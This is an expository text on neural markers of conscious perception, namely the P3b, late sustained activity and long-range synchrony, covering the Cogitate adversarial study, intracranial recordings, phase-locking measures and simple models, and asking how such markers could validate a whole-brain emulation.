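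In the invented example above, the word was always relevant in the woman's ten sessions, and her emulation passed by producing a P3b of similar size. An emulation that produced the same wave for every visible word, relevant or not, would also have passed. A better test would first record the original person in all four combinations from the 2014 experiment, then check that her emulation matches her in each one. Some people may produce a small P3b to irrelevant colours, as the 2014 group did on average, so "absent" should mean close to that person's own value, not exactly zero. A test that checked only for the presence of a P3b would be too easy to pass, since even small models can produce a similar response.

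If the P3b is missing when the word is relevant, investigators should first check that the emulation was awake, understood the task and did it correctly. If all of this is true, some process that normally accompanies the task is missing or works differently, but the emulation may still have seen the word.

Investigators could also check an emulation's perception on every irrelevant trial. Pitts and colleagues suggested interrupting people now and then to ask what they had just seen, but warned that frequent questions would make the irrelevant stimuli relevant. Investigators could save the emulation's state just after each word, start a copy from that state, and ask the copy what it saw. The original run would continue without the question, so the emulated person would have no reason to start watching for the words.

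Investigators could also measure the P3b on a single trial. They would run the emulation twice from the same saved state with the same random numbers, once with the word and once without, and subtract one run's voltage from the other's. If the P3b to irrelevant words came at irregular times, it would be visible in these single-trial differences even though averaging had flattened it. Apart from the response to the word, the two runs would have to stay similar for about half a second. Small differences can grow quickly in a network of neurons, so the investigators would need to check how far the runs drift apart after a tiny disturbance that the emulated person doesn't notice.

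## Late sustained activity

A person who looks at a photograph for a second and a half usually feels that they see it the whole time, but the P3b, if one occurs, ends well before the photograph disappears. One might expect any brain activity that accompanies the experience to last as long as the experience does. Late sustained activity, which continues beyond about 300 milliseconds, is an obvious candidate for such activity. Its duration depends on the brain region and on what the person has to do with the image.

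### Telling a stable code from a changing one

The brain can retain information about an image in one persistent pattern of activity, or in a series of different patterns that each carry the information for a while. Researchers distinguish these possibilities using temporal generalisation. They train a decoder, a classifier like the one Sergent and colleagues used for vowels, to tell faces from objects using only the activity at one moment, such as 300 milliseconds after the image appeared. They then test that decoder on the activity at every other moment, and repeat the process with a decoder trained at each of those moments.

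The scores go on a grid with training time along one axis and testing time along the other. Suppose the same pattern lasts from 200 to 700 milliseconds. A decoder trained at any moment in that period works at all the others, so the high scores fill a square. If five patterns follow one another instead, each lasting 100 milliseconds, a decoder works only during the pattern it was trained on, and the high scores form five small squares along the diagonal. Ordinary decoding, which trains and tests at the same moment, would do equally well in both cases, so it can't distinguish a stable code from a changing one.

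Workspace theorists have looked for squares, or at least thick diagonals, as a sign of conscious access. Dehaene's *L'ignition, une signature cérébrale de l'accès à la conscience* describes an MEG experiment he published with King and Pescetelli in 2016. A grid flashed at varying contrast, and people compared its angle with a later one and rated how visible it had been. A typical decoder worked for 447 milliseconds when people saw the grid and 288 milliseconds when they didn't. Unseen grids went through nearly all the same stages of processing, but more weakly and briefly. People judged the angle of unseen grids correctly 58 per cent of the time, slightly but reliably better than guessing. Late activity can therefore occur without reported awareness, so an investigator who found it in an emulation would still need to know how strong and long-lasting it should be to suggest conscious access.

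### The Cogitate experiment

The grids in that experiment appeared only for an instant, so it couldn't show what happens when an image stays in view. The Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of workspace theory, supporters of integrated information theory, and researchers committed to neither, tested this. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results. Both camps agreed beforehand on the design and on which results would count against them, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

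Of the 256 participants, 120 were recorded with functional MRI, 102 with MEG and 34 with intracranial electrodes. The researchers used about a third of the MRI and MEG data to settle their analysis methods, then tested the predictions on data from the remaining 73 MRI and 65 MEG participants. Intracranial data are too rare to divide in this way.

People saw one clear image at a time in the centre of a screen, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The images were faces, objects, letters and "false fonts" (meaningless shapes resembling letters), and each could face forwards, left or right. In some blocks of trials, people watched for one particular face and one particular object. The other faces and objects were relevant because people had to check them against the targets. Letters and false fonts were irrelevant. In other blocks, the roles were reversed. For most of the tests of duration and synchrony,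 the researchers focused mainly on irrelevant images, to reduce the influence of the task.

The two camps registered these predictions:

| | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Content** | Decoding works best at the back of the cortex, and adding prefrontal activity doesn't improve it | Decoding works in prefrontal cortex |
| **Duration** | Activity at the back of the cortex carries the content for as long as the image is visible | Prefrontal cortex ignites 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the image appears, and again after it disappears |
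| **Synchrony** | Face and object areas stay synchronised with early visual cortex throughout | Face and object areas synchronise briefly with prefrontal cortex |

Workspace theorists proposed that experience can continue between the two ignitions without sustained activity, because the brain stores the content in a silent form until something changes.

### What the recordings showed

Decoders trained on intracranial responses to irrelevant images could tell relevant faces from relevant objects. Using recordings from the back of the cortex, they were more than 95 per cent accurate for about as long as the image was on the screen. Using recordings from prefrontal cortex, they reached about 70 per cent, but only from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 seconds after the image appeared, however long it stayed. MEG also showed long-lasting decoding at the back and brief decoding at the front.

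Prefrontal cortex also carried less detail. With all three methods, the researchers could decode a face's orientation from posterior cortex. From prefrontal cortex, they could not decode it with intracranial electrodes or functional MRI, and MEG reached only 35 per cent accuracy, where chance was 33. Signals leaking from the back of the head could explain that result. The intracranial recordings from prefrontal cortex also showed no sign of which particular face or object a person was looking at. Adding prefrontal activity to a decoder that already used posterior activity did not improve decoding. Both camps had expected this, since workspace neurons are supposed to broadcast information without adding to it.

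Only 25 of 657 posterior electrodes picked up activity that lasted as long as the image. Twelve of these, mostly in early visual areas, did so for every category, and the other 13 for particular categories, mostly faces. Of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces, only eight tracked duration, and most of the others responded briefly when the face appeared. Information about a face's orientation faded after half a second, although the orientation had not changed. Integrated information theory therefore passed the agreed test of duration, but the result for orientation was not what its supporters expected.

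Workspace theory did worse on duration. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when the image appeared, but none of them showed the predicted pair of responses, one when the image appeared and one when it disappeared. A search with looser criteria found one electrode that responded both times, but after only 0.15 seconds, earlier than predicted. Poor sensitivity is unlikely to explain the failure, because the same analysis found paired responses at ten electrodes in visual cortex. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, an outside reading of the results, draws the same conclusion. But each electrode pools the activity of many neurons, so a response in a few scattered cells could still have been missed.

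The synchrony results supported neither camp on the preregistered measure, which compares the timing of rhythms in two areas. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that face and object areas would show sustained synchrony with early visual cortex in the faster gamma band. The areas did synchronise, but briefly and at low frequencies, and most of this synchrony probably arose because they were responding to the same image. The intracranial recordings showed no content-specific synchrony with prefrontal cortex in the predicted period.

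The researchers then tried a second measure, based on whether two signals rise and fall in strength together. Intracranial recordings now showed a brief link between prefrontal cortex and both face and object areas, at about the time workspace theorists had predicted. Links with early visual cortex were again brief. This result favours workspace theory, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers turned to this measure after the registered one had failed. The test of integrated information theory was also limited by having only 12 electrodes in early visual cortex, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex.

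### How each camp reads the outcome

Ferrante and colleagues, writing for the neutral researchers, declined to pick a winner between the two theories. They considered the lack of sustained synchrony the most direct challenge to integrated information theory, and the lack of a second ignition the most substantial challenge to workspace theory.

Supporters of integrated information theory see the results as evidence that the back of the cortex is sufficient for visual experience. They attribute the missing synchrony mainly to having too few electrodes in early visual cortex, and accept that they may have predicted the wrong frequency. They also point out that small eye movements become more common about half a second after an image appears. These movements shift the image across the retina, so different neurons could start responding to its details, which would make a lasting pattern look like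 a fading one.

Workspace theorists, in their written reply *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, count the burst of prefrontal activity as a confirmed prediction because it came at the right time however long the image lasted, and even when the image was irrelevant. They also object that everyone could see every image, so the experiment never compared conscious with unconscious processing. Dehaene (2026), in *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, adds that sustained activity in visual cortex is a poor test of integrated information theory, since visual neurons keep responding selectively to images even under general anaesthesia.

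That last objection seems right. A simulated visual cortex that kept responding to its input would reproduce the posterior result whether or not the emulation was conscious. The workspace camp's defence of the missing second ignition is less convincing. Dehaene now says that the second ignition was "NOT a core prediction" and depends on where people direct their attention. The protocol did make the prediction conditional on people consciously detecting the image's disappearance, which nobody checked on each trial. Still, the camp had agreed that a missing second ignition would count against its theory, and it is hard to believe that people regularly failed to notice a large, clear image being replaced by a blank screen.

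Because all the images were visible, the experiment is better evidence of what conscious perception doesn't need than of what produces it. If people saw the images throughout, they did so without sustained prefrontal activity that these electrodes could detect. A surprise memory test in a separate experiment confirmed that people had been conscious of both relevant and irrelevant images. But remembering a face shows only that the person saw it at some point, so awareness of each image may have been brief, as Dehaene suggests.

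### Recordings from inside the brain, with and without reports

Other intracranial studies find long-lasting activity at the back of the brain and brief activity at the front. In *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics*, Vishne, Gerber and colleagues (2023) showed ten patients with epilepsy images for different lengths of time. In sensory areas, the pattern that distinguished one image from another stayed stable even though the overall amount of activity changed greatly. Frontal and parietal areas carried information about the image only briefly after it appeared. An investigator who measured only the amount of activity in an emulation's visual cortex might therefore wrongly conclude that it no longer represented an image.

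Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, reviewed 37 human intracranial studies published between 2001 and 2025. Much of this evidence has the weakness that affected early work on the P3b. The review lists 20 studies that compared seen with unseen images using electrodes that record from populations of neurons, and 18 of them relied entirely on reports. The findings vary with the kind of experiment:

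| | Faint or masked images, with reports | Faint images, no reports | Clear images, no report on most of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Back of the cortex** | Stronger late activity when people see the image | Activity in ventral visual cortex still distinguishes stronger from weaker faces | Content decodable for about as long as the image lasts |
| **Prefrontal cortex** | Stronger activity when people see the image, sometimes sustained | No such difference found | Content decodable only briefly after the image appears |

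The middle column comes from a single study of 29 patients by Stockart and colleagues. They trained decoders to recognise whether a patient had reported seeing a face, then applied them to activity recorded while patients watched faces at two intensities without responding. The decoders could distinguish the intensities using activity in ventral visual cortex, but not using parietal or frontal activity. Stockart and colleagues warn against treating this as proof that frontal areas play no part in conscious perception. Patients probably paid less attention when they had nothing to report, and the electrodes may have been too coarse.

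Coarse measurements could miss differences in what a person perceives. If half the neurons in a patch of prefrontal cortex prefer upward motion and the other half prefer downward motion, the patch as a whole may be equally active whichever the person sees. Only recordings from individual neurons would show the difference. Dehaene describes how Kapoor, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2022) made such recordings in monkeys during binocular rivalry, in which each eye gets a different image and perception switches between them. One image moved up and the other down. The monkeys didn't report what they saw, but their eyes drifted in the direction they perceived, which let the researchers follow their perception. Prefrontal neurons that preferred one direction switched on when the monkeys perceived it and off when they didn't, both when perception changed by itself and when the experimenters changed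 the image.

This is good evidence that prefrontal cortex can represent what an animal sees when no report is required. It doesn't show that the activity is necessary for seeing, and the monkeys may have been thinking about the motion anyway. The result also doesn't fit well with the brief bursts in people, since a neuron that switches off when perception changes was presumably active until then. Rivalry may require more sustained activity than viewing an ordinary picture, because a competing image could replace the current one at any time. Nobody seems to have tested this by recording the same neurons during rivalry and during a long look at a single image.

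### An ignition that need not last

In his 2026 lectures, Dehaene says that ignition must last at least about 100 to 200 milliseconds, and that it lasts longer if a person needs to use the content. He cites a study by Bellet, Gay and colleagues (2022) in which monkeys passively watched a stream of pictures, one every 100 milliseconds. Their prefrontal neurons still encoded each picture, but the late phase of activity was much shorter than usual. The Cogitate results also give some support to the idea that use prolongs the activity, because prefrontal information about faces and objects was stronger and lasted longer when those images were relevant to the task.

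In 2026, Dehaene, Lepauvre, Engeser and Melloni ran a further experiment with images from the Cogitate study to find out how long an image occupies the workspace. They used an effect called the psychological refractory period. When two tasks come close together, people respond slowly to the second, as if it had to wait for the first to clear a bottleneck. Here the second task was a decision about a sound. An image's appearance slowed that decision considerably, even when the image wasn't a target and required no response. The image's disappearance had very little effect, which might only reflect people's expectations about when the sound would come. According to Dehaene, the delays match the length of the prefrontal bursts.

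The experiment measures how long ignition lasts without using brain recordings, and it supports the claim that irrelevant images briefly occupy some limited resource. It doesn't show that people stop seeing an image once the resource is free. That follows only if being conscious of an image means having it in the workspace, which is disputed.

Dehaene has better grounds for saying that the timing of experience can differ from that of the stimulus. *La temporalité du traitement conscient* (Dehaene, 2026) describes experiments in which people judged a sound and then a letter. When the two came close together, people responded to the letter much later than usual but didn't notice the delay. They believed that the letter had appeared at about the time they finished with the sound, or later. In another study (Sergent et al., 2013), a cue that drew attention to the location of a faint grid made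 people more likely to see the grid, even when the cue came after the grid had gone. So if an emulation's late activity began later than usual in tasks like these, the emulation might be reproducing human timing faithfully.

### What the shorter ignition does to the test

Under the prediction that global workspace theorists originally registered, an emulated person who looks at a face for 1.5 seconds should show ignition in prefrontal cortex soon after the face appears, and again about 1.8 to 2 seconds after it first appeared, once it has gone. An emulation that showed only the first burst would have failed the test. But the human participants in the Cogitate study also showed only the first burst, so it would be unreasonable to require the second from an emulation.

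The revised account allows a burst of 150 milliseconds if the person merely notices the face, and much longer activity if they go on thinking about it. Almost any duration then fits, unless investigators can establish independently what the person was thinking. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up in monkeys and mice that has the same difficulty. Workspace theorists now predict that prefrontal decoding will last as long as the animal consciously perceives the stimulus, and make no strong prediction about its disappearance. If decoding stops early, they can say that the animal's awareness stopped early too.

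Workspace theory now has two explanations for why prefrontal activity ends while the image is still being shown. In the registered version, the experience continues and the brain stores its content silently. In Dehaene's lectures, the experience itself may have been brief. Both explanations predict the same short burst, but they differ on what the person experiences during the last second of a long image. An emulation that reproduced the burst would therefore not help decide between them. Its reports would not help either, because a faithful copy would describe its experience as the original did.

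Duration is still a useful validation target because investigators can compare the emulation's activity with the original person's without knowing how long an experience lasts.

### Seeing an image and keeping it in mind

Working memory is the main rival explanation for late activity. People who must report a faint pattern after a delay have to remember it, and they can do so only if they saw it or at least picked up something about it. The activity that maintains this memory will therefore last for a long time and differ between seen and unseen trials, as a marker of experience would. Stockart and colleagues suggest this explanation for a study in which prefrontal activity was sustained when patients had seen the pattern. The patients had to wait 650 milliseconds before they could prepare a response, which kept movement out of the recording but also gave them a reason to remember the pattern.

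Working memory can also hold information without sustained activity, or without awareness. The silent storage that workspace theorists propose would leave no lasting pattern of activity for a decoder to detect, perhaps because the information is stored in temporary changes in synaptic strength. The people who judged the angle of unseen grids slightly better than chance had kept some information about them until the second grid appeared.

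A simple experiment could separate some of these possibilities by showing faces for 0.5 or 1.5 seconds and, in half of the blocks, asking the person to remember each face for three seconds. Activity that lasts longer when the face is shown for longer, in both kinds of block, is probably a response to the face being there. Activity that continues after the face has gone, but only in the memory blocks, is probably working memory.

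An emulation would make silent storage much easier to study. Investigators could train a decoder to find information about the face in the strengths of the simulated synapses after the neurons' firing had returned to normal, then reset those synapses to see whether the emulated person forgot the face. This would only work if the emulation included synaptic changes that last about a second. Without them, memory in the emulation might depend on continued firing, and the emulation would then show more late activity than the original brain.

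### Matching duration, region and content

An emulation should match all three together, because each is easy to match alone. Many circuits can stay active for 1.5 seconds. A response in the right part of visual cortex might reflect only the image's brightness, as might the responses at the 12 electrodes that tracked duration for every category. A decoder might find a face somewhere in the emulation simply because the camera's input contains one. A more demanding test would require particular sites in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, to carry information about a face for about as long as it is shown, and would require that information to disappear from prefrontal cortex within half a second when the face is irrelevant.

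Investigators could seldom set such a target for one person. Only about 4 per cent of the posterior electrodes in the Cogitate study tracked duration. If a patient had 20 posterior electrodes, each with an independent 4 per cent chance of tracking duration, the chance that none did would be about 0.96²⁰, or 44 per cent. In that case, an emulation of the patient should also show no sustained activity at those 20 sites, even if other parts of its visual cortex stayed active. Most people will never have electrodes in their brains, and measurements from outside the head may be a poor substitute, because the MEG recordings did not clearly show either theory's predicted time course.

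The Cogitate recordings are public, so investigators can use them as a population norm. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* describes the MEG and EEG portion and notes that different people took part in the MRI and intracranial portions. The data therefore don't show the same person's late activity measured with all the methods.

An emulation's activity can be too sustained. If the wrong mix of receptors kept its prefrontal cortex active for the full 1.5 seconds that each task-irrelevant picture was shown, the emulation would differ from the people in the Cogitate study, whose prefrontal response lasted only a fraction of that time.

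## Long-range synchrony

A model could reproduce how strongly and for how long each brain area responds to a word, but still get the timing between areas wrong. Activity in many areas rises and falls rhythmically, and some researchers think that distant areas exchange information more easily when their rhythms keep a steady relation. *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness* (2017) describes an early and influential version of this idea, the "40 Hz hypothesis", in which synchrony in the gamma band, at roughly 30 to 100 cycles per second (hertz), binds scattered activity together and accompanies conscious perception. Later experiments have produced conflicting results about the frequency and timing.

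### Measuring phase-locking

The phase of a rhythm is its position in the cycle, such as a peak or a trough, expressed as an angle from 0 to 360 degrees. Two areas are phase-locked if the difference between their phases is about the same on every trial. They don't have to peak together, since one can always lag the other by a quarter of a cycle. The usual measure is the phase-locking value:

PLV = |(1/N) Σ exp(i(φ₁ − φ₂))|

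φ₁ and φ₂ are the phases of the two areas on one trial, and N is the number of trials. Each trial contributes an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction of the phase difference. The PLV is the length of the average arrow.

| Phase differences on four trials | PLV |
|---|---|
| 90°, 90°, 90°, 90° | 1 |
| 0°, 30°, 60°, 90° | 0.84 |
| 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 0 |

*A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls* (Bastos and Schoffelen, 2016) uses examples like the first and last rows. The arrows in the last row point right, up, left and down, so they cancel out.

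### An early burst and a late one

In *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception*, Melloni, Molina and colleagues (2007) recorded EEG from 15 people who had to say whether two words were the same. The first word appeared for 33 milliseconds between two masks, and the second about half a second later. The researchers made the first word visible or invisible by changing the brightness of the masks. People answered correctly on 94.5 per cent of trials when the first word was visible and 52.2 per cent when it was not, which is no better than guessing.

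When the first word was visible, rhythms at 50 to 57 hertz were more closely phase-locked across the scalp between 80 and 130 milliseconds after it appeared. The rhythms were no stronger, and the average voltage did not differ until 130 milliseconds. In a separate experiment with 20 people, an invisible word sped up decisions about a related word by 15 milliseconds, so the brain had processed the invisible words to some extent. Melloni and colleagues conclude that the brain's responses to seen and unseen words differ first in how areas coordinate, and suggest that the early burst of synchrony may trigger ignition.

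The effect was statistically weak (p = 0.044), and the researchers had chosen its time and frequency window using the same data. Each phase estimate used 128 milliseconds of signal, so the timing is less precise than "80 to 130 milliseconds" suggests.

Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, found a later burst of synchrony at lower frequencies. They recorded from 176 sites in the brains of ten patients with epilepsy while words appeared for 29 milliseconds. The words were invisible when followed by a mask and visible without one. Across 1,283 pairs of sites, visible words increased phase-locking in the beta band (13 to 30 hertz) between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the word appeared, but masked words did not. High-gamma activity grew much stronger at individual sites when words were visible, but the sites did not synchronise at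 those frequencies.

Pairs of sites in opposite hemispheres showed the same beta effect, so the synchrony extended over long distances. But only two patients had frontal electrodes, and the researchers could rarely record from the front and back of the same brain. They therefore couldn't test whether frontal and visual areas synchronise during conscious perception, as workspace theory predicts. The 1,283 pairs came from only ten people, so they are not independent. The paper's p-values (below 10⁻⁶ for the difference between visible and masked words) therefore overstate the certainty.

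Gaillard and colleagues also used Granger causality to examine the direction of influence between brain sites. This method tests whether one site's past activity helps predict another site's activity beyond what the second site's own past predicts. Visible words increased influence in both directions between 300 and 500 milliseconds, with slightly more going from back to front, though that imbalance was marginal (p = 0.039 before correction for multiple tests). With masked words, more influence unexpectedly went from front to back between 200 and 300 milliseconds, perhaps because patients were straining to make out the word.

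The two experiments place the decisive event at different frequencies and at times about 200 milliseconds apart. Gaillard and colleagues found nothing specific to visible words before 150 milliseconds, and Melloni and colleagues, who searched from 10 to 100 hertz, report no late beta effect. Differences between the tasks may explain part of this disagreement. Melloni's participants could not decide anything until the second word appeared, whereas Gaillard's patients had to judge the emotional tone of each word straight away and could do so only for visible words. The late beta synchrony may therefore reflect the judgement. It is more open to this objection than Melloni's effect, although its location in the brain is known more precisely.

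### Other sources of synchrony

Two scalp electrodes can appear synchronised because both pick up the same source. The source's voltage spreads almost instantly, so its rhythm reaches them at the same phase or at exactly opposite phases. Researchers can discard synchrony at these phase differences, but this also removes any real synchrony there. Melloni and colleagues argue that this spread does not explain the synchrony they found, because the phase differences were not centred on zero and the synchrony did not fade with distance. These are good arguments, but Bastos and Schoffelen show in simulations that switching on one unconnected source can create false differences between conditions, even in a measure that ignores synchrony at zero lag. Gaillard and colleagues reduced the problem by subtracting the signals of neighbouring contacts, which leaves mostly local activity.

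Two areas can also synchronise without communicating if a third area drives both. If the third area's signal reaches one slightly before the other, the first will seem to influence the second. The thalamus, a deep brain structure connected to most of the cortex, is a plausible driver. Bastos and Schoffelen cite recordings from the thalamus and two visual areas in which alpha-band synchrony between the visual areas almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for the thalamic signal. Researchers can reliably correct for a shared driver only by recording it, and patients seldom have electrodes everywhere a driver might be.

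The stimulus is itself a shared input. If two areas each respond at a fixed delay after it appears, their phase difference will be consistent across trials, as probably happened in the Cogitate study. Sustained responses to visible words could have contributed to Gaillard's beta effect in the same way.

Noise affects a weak rhythm more, making its phase harder to estimate, so the PLV can rise when a rhythm grows stronger even if the connection between the areas hasn't changed. This probably doesn't explain Gaillard's result, since the beta rhythms weakened as their synchrony increased. Measures of direction are more easily distorted. When Bastos and Schoffelen simulated two sources that influenced each other equally and added noise to one recording, the source with the clean recording appeared to dominate. One check is to analyse the recordings backwards in time, which should reverse a real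 imbalance but not one caused by noise. Gaillard's small imbalance, from the back of the brain to the front, would need to pass this test.

The PLV is also too high when there are few trials. If phase differences are random, the PLV over N trials averages about 0.89/√N, which is 0.28 for 10 trials and 0.09 for 100. An experimenter who compared 10 seen trials with 100 missed ones would therefore find a higher PLV on the seen trials even if neither set had any synchrony. Experimenters can avoid this by using equal numbers of trials, or by using pairwise phase consistency, which does not have this bias.

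Eye movements are a particular problem when measuring gamma rhythms from the scalp. The eye muscles produce a brief electrical spike with each tiny movement, and many electrodes can pick it up at once as a burst of gamma. Kronemer and colleagues found that people made fewer of these movements when they saw a face, so this contamination could differ between seen and missed trials.

Attention can increase gamma synchrony too. Tallon-Baudry (2012), in *On the Neural Mechanisms Subserving Consciousness and Attention*, proposes that attention and consciousness have separate mechanisms that both influence a person's decision about what to report. If so, synchrony could be greater when people report seeing a stimulus because they were paying more attention, even if the synchrony did not directly contribute to the experience.

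### Gamma without perception, synchrony without consciousness

In one of the intracranial experiments that Stockart and colleagues review, six patients looked at degraded pictures, some of which they had already seen in clear form. Patients reported seeing a picture more often if it was less degraded or if they already knew it. Seven sites in visual cortex responded to particular categories of picture. High-gamma activity increased with image quality at six of them, but it did not increase with familiarity at any of the seven. Either this activity does not track perception, or familiarity changed what patients reported without changing what they saw.

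In another experiment in the review, nine patients viewed a ring whose visibility depended on the contrast of the ring before it. They did not have to report on it at that moment. High-gamma activity in the occipital, temporal and frontal lobes rose when the ring was invisible and fell when it was visible. This result is hard to interpret because the contrast of the preceding ring also differed between the two conditions. Both experiments measured the strength of local gamma activity. They are evidence against using it as a marker, but they don't test whether synchrony between areas tracks perception.

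Epileptic seizures provide more direct evidence about synchrony. *Altered synchrony and loss of consciousness during frontal lobe seizures* examined 52 seizures in 24 patients with electrodes in their brains. Synchrony was highest in the seizures that impaired consciousness most. This was also true in prefrontal and parietal cortex, where workspace neurons are thought to be dense. *Distinct signatures of loss of consciousness* also describes a brain-wide rise in high-gamma activity when seizures spread and patients lost consciousness. This activity was especially synchronous in deep areas.

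Bartolomei and Naccache (2011), in *The Global Workspace (GW) Theory of Consciousness and Epilepsy*, suggest that too much synchrony prevents the network from forming enough distinct patterns to represent anything. Conscious processing would then require synchrony above a minimum and below a maximum. El Youssef, Jegou and colleagues (2022), in *Consciousness alteration in focal epilepsy is related to loss of signal complexity*, found some support for this in 36 temporal lobe seizures. Signals became more regular and predictable during the seizures that impaired awareness most, and this loss of complexity extended well beyond the temporal lobes.

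According to a rival account, seizures cause loss of consciousness by disrupting the deep structures that keep the cortex awake, rather than through synchrony. *Impaired consciousness in temporal lobe seizures* supports this account. It examined 63 seizures in 26 patients and found more slow waves, at 1 to 2 hertz, in frontal and parietal cortex when patients became unresponsive. Under either account, high synchrony is not sufficient for consciousness. A test of an emulation should therefore set both an upper and a lower limit on synchrony, because an emulation with too little inhibition might be having something like a seizure.

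It is still unclear whether the synchrony that accompanies perception persists when participants don't have to report what they perceive. Stockart and colleagues point out in their 2026 review that none of the intracranial studies linking synchrony to perception controlled for reporting. The Cogitate study included task-irrelevant images, but it could not settle the question because all of its images were visible.

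### What an emulation has to get right

The frequency at which distant areas synchronise depends on how long signals take to travel between them. According to Gaillard and colleagues, gamma rhythms, with cycles of 10 to 30 milliseconds, may synchronise only over delays of about 1 to 3 milliseconds. Beta rhythms have longer cycles, so they can synchronise over the delays of 5 to 15 milliseconds between distant areas. Earlier simulations of the workspace had predicted gamma synchrony, in one case at 40 to 45 hertz, but those frequencies depended on the delays the modellers chose, and nobody knew the human delays in detail. When Gaillard and colleagues recorded from patients, they found beta synchrony instead.

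The builders of an emulation would have to estimate the delay of each fibre from its length, thickness and insulation. A constant delay between a sender and a receiver does not lower the PLV, because it only shifts the phase difference. Variation in the delay does. If arrival times vary from trial to trial in a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ, and nothing else disturbs a rhythm of frequency f, then:

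PLV = exp(−(2πfσ)²/2)

When timing varies by 5 milliseconds, the phase-locking value (PLV) is 0.82 at 20 hertz but only 0.25 at 53 hertz. An emulation whose timing is slightly too variable might therefore reproduce Gaillard's beta synchrony but not Melloni's gamma synchrony.

Gamma rhythms also depend on fast inhibitory neurons. Excitatory cells activate the inhibitory ones, which then silence the excitatory cells until the inhibition wears off and the cycle starts again. If simulated inhibition fades too slowly, the rhythm will be too slow even if the wiring is correct.

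The simulation's time step can create the artificial synchrony that Linssen and Koene warn about, and it can also distort timing. A simple program with a step of 1 millisecond has to round every delay to a whole number of milliseconds. One millisecond is 7 degrees of a cycle at 20 hertz and 19 degrees at 53 hertz.

Without random variation between trials, the phases would be identical every time and the PLV would be 1 for every pair of areas, connected or not. The activity before the stimulus also has to be realistic. Koenig and He (2025), in *Spontaneous slow cortical potentials and brain oscillations independently influence conscious visual perception*, studied two MEG datasets and found that ongoing rhythms and slower fluctuations each affect whether a person sees a faint image.

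### Tracing synchrony to its source

Investigators could record every area of an emulation, including the thalamus, so their recordings would include any area that synchronized two others by driving both. They could also read neural activity directly, without interference from the skull, the eye muscles or a second source reaching the same electrode. They could then compare this activity with the calculated EEG to check how much of the synchrony on the simulated scalp came from synchrony between neurons, which would also help researchers interpret recordings from living people.

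Suppose a visual area and a frontal area synchronise at 20 hertz when the emulated person sees a word. Investigators could save the emulation's state just before the word appears and record every input to the two areas as it runs. They could then rerun the two areas from the saved state with the direct fibres between them switched off, replaying all other inputs unchanged. Any synchrony that disappeared must have depended on the direct fibres. If they instead cut the fibres and let the whole brain run, activity elsewhere would also change, and they could not tell which change had mattered. The replayed inputs would still include signals that had travelled between the two areas indirectly, such as through the thalamus, so investigators would have to test those routes separately.

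They could also test whether access requires synchrony by leaving the connections in place and disturbing only their timing. If they delayed each spike travelling between the areas by a different random amount, with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds, the formula above implies that the arriving signal would lose about three-quarters of its rhythm at 53 hertz but less than a fifth at 20 hertz. If the emulated person still saw and used the word as before, access would not depend on strong gamma synchrony between those areas. If the person missed the word, the result would be harder to interpret, because the delays might also have garbled the information the spikes carried.

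## Models and machines that show the markers without copying a brain

A marker in an emulation would prove little if almost anything could show it. Simple forms of two markers, synchrony and activity that outlasts the stimulus, occur in things nothing like a brain. Pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam can fall into step, and a light switch stays on after the finger has left it. Ignition and the P3b seem to require more, but researchers have produced versions of both in small computer models and have measured something like ignition in ordinary language models.

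### A P3b-like wave from changing beliefs

The active inference framework treats perception and action as statistical reasoning. A model of this kind assigns probabilities to the possible causes of its input and adjusts them to fit that input, changing them no more than the evidence requires. In *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024) used such a model to simulate the local-global test, in which an unexpected sequence of tones normally produces a P3b.

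Their model has two levels. The lower level follows the tones from moment to moment, and the upper level works out which pattern they form. Over ten trials the model learned which pattern to expect, and the tenth sequence either fitted that expectation or broke it. When the sequence broke the expectation, the upper level produced a P3b-like wave. When a tone differed from those just before it, the lower level produced an earlier wave, similar to the mismatch negativity.

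The researchers calculate these waves from probabilities rather than measuring voltages. They treat the probability of each belief as the firing rate of a group of neurons, and the rate at which that probability changes as the recorded wave. Suppose the probability of "this is the odd pattern" goes from 5 per cent to 10, 50, 90 and then 95. The changes are 5, 40, 40 and 5 percentage points, which make a bump when plotted. Any program that revises a probability sharply will produce a similar bump.

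To imitate sleep, the researchers lowered the upper level's certainty about how its pattern would carry over from one moment to the next. They link this certainty to noradrenaline, which is low during sleep. The P3b-like wave almost vanished and the earlier wave survived, as happens in sleeping people. But they chose the change to reproduce that finding, so it was not a held-out test. They also note that the model explains why the late wave is missing in sleep, but not why sleepers lose consciousness.

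An earlier model from the same line of work simulated masked images with and without reports. The P3b-like wave appeared only with reports. Without them, the upper level's belief was still strong enough for the model to have reported the image nearly every time. A two-level program can therefore reproduce the P3b's dependence on the task, which is a harder test than producing a wave. It can't reproduce a particular person's wave in microvolts and milliseconds, or its pattern across the scalp, because it simulates no tissue from which to calculate them.

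### Activity that spreads or dies out

Tagliazucchi (2017), in *The signatures of conscious access and phenomenology*, modelled conscious access with even less. The model divides the human cortex into 998 patches, connected according to brain scans of five healthy men. Each patch is inactive, active or recovering, and follows three rules:

1. An inactive patch becomes active if its connections from active patches add up to more than a threshold.
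2. An active patch starts recovering at the next step.
3. A recovering patch cannot be activated. At each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming inactive again.

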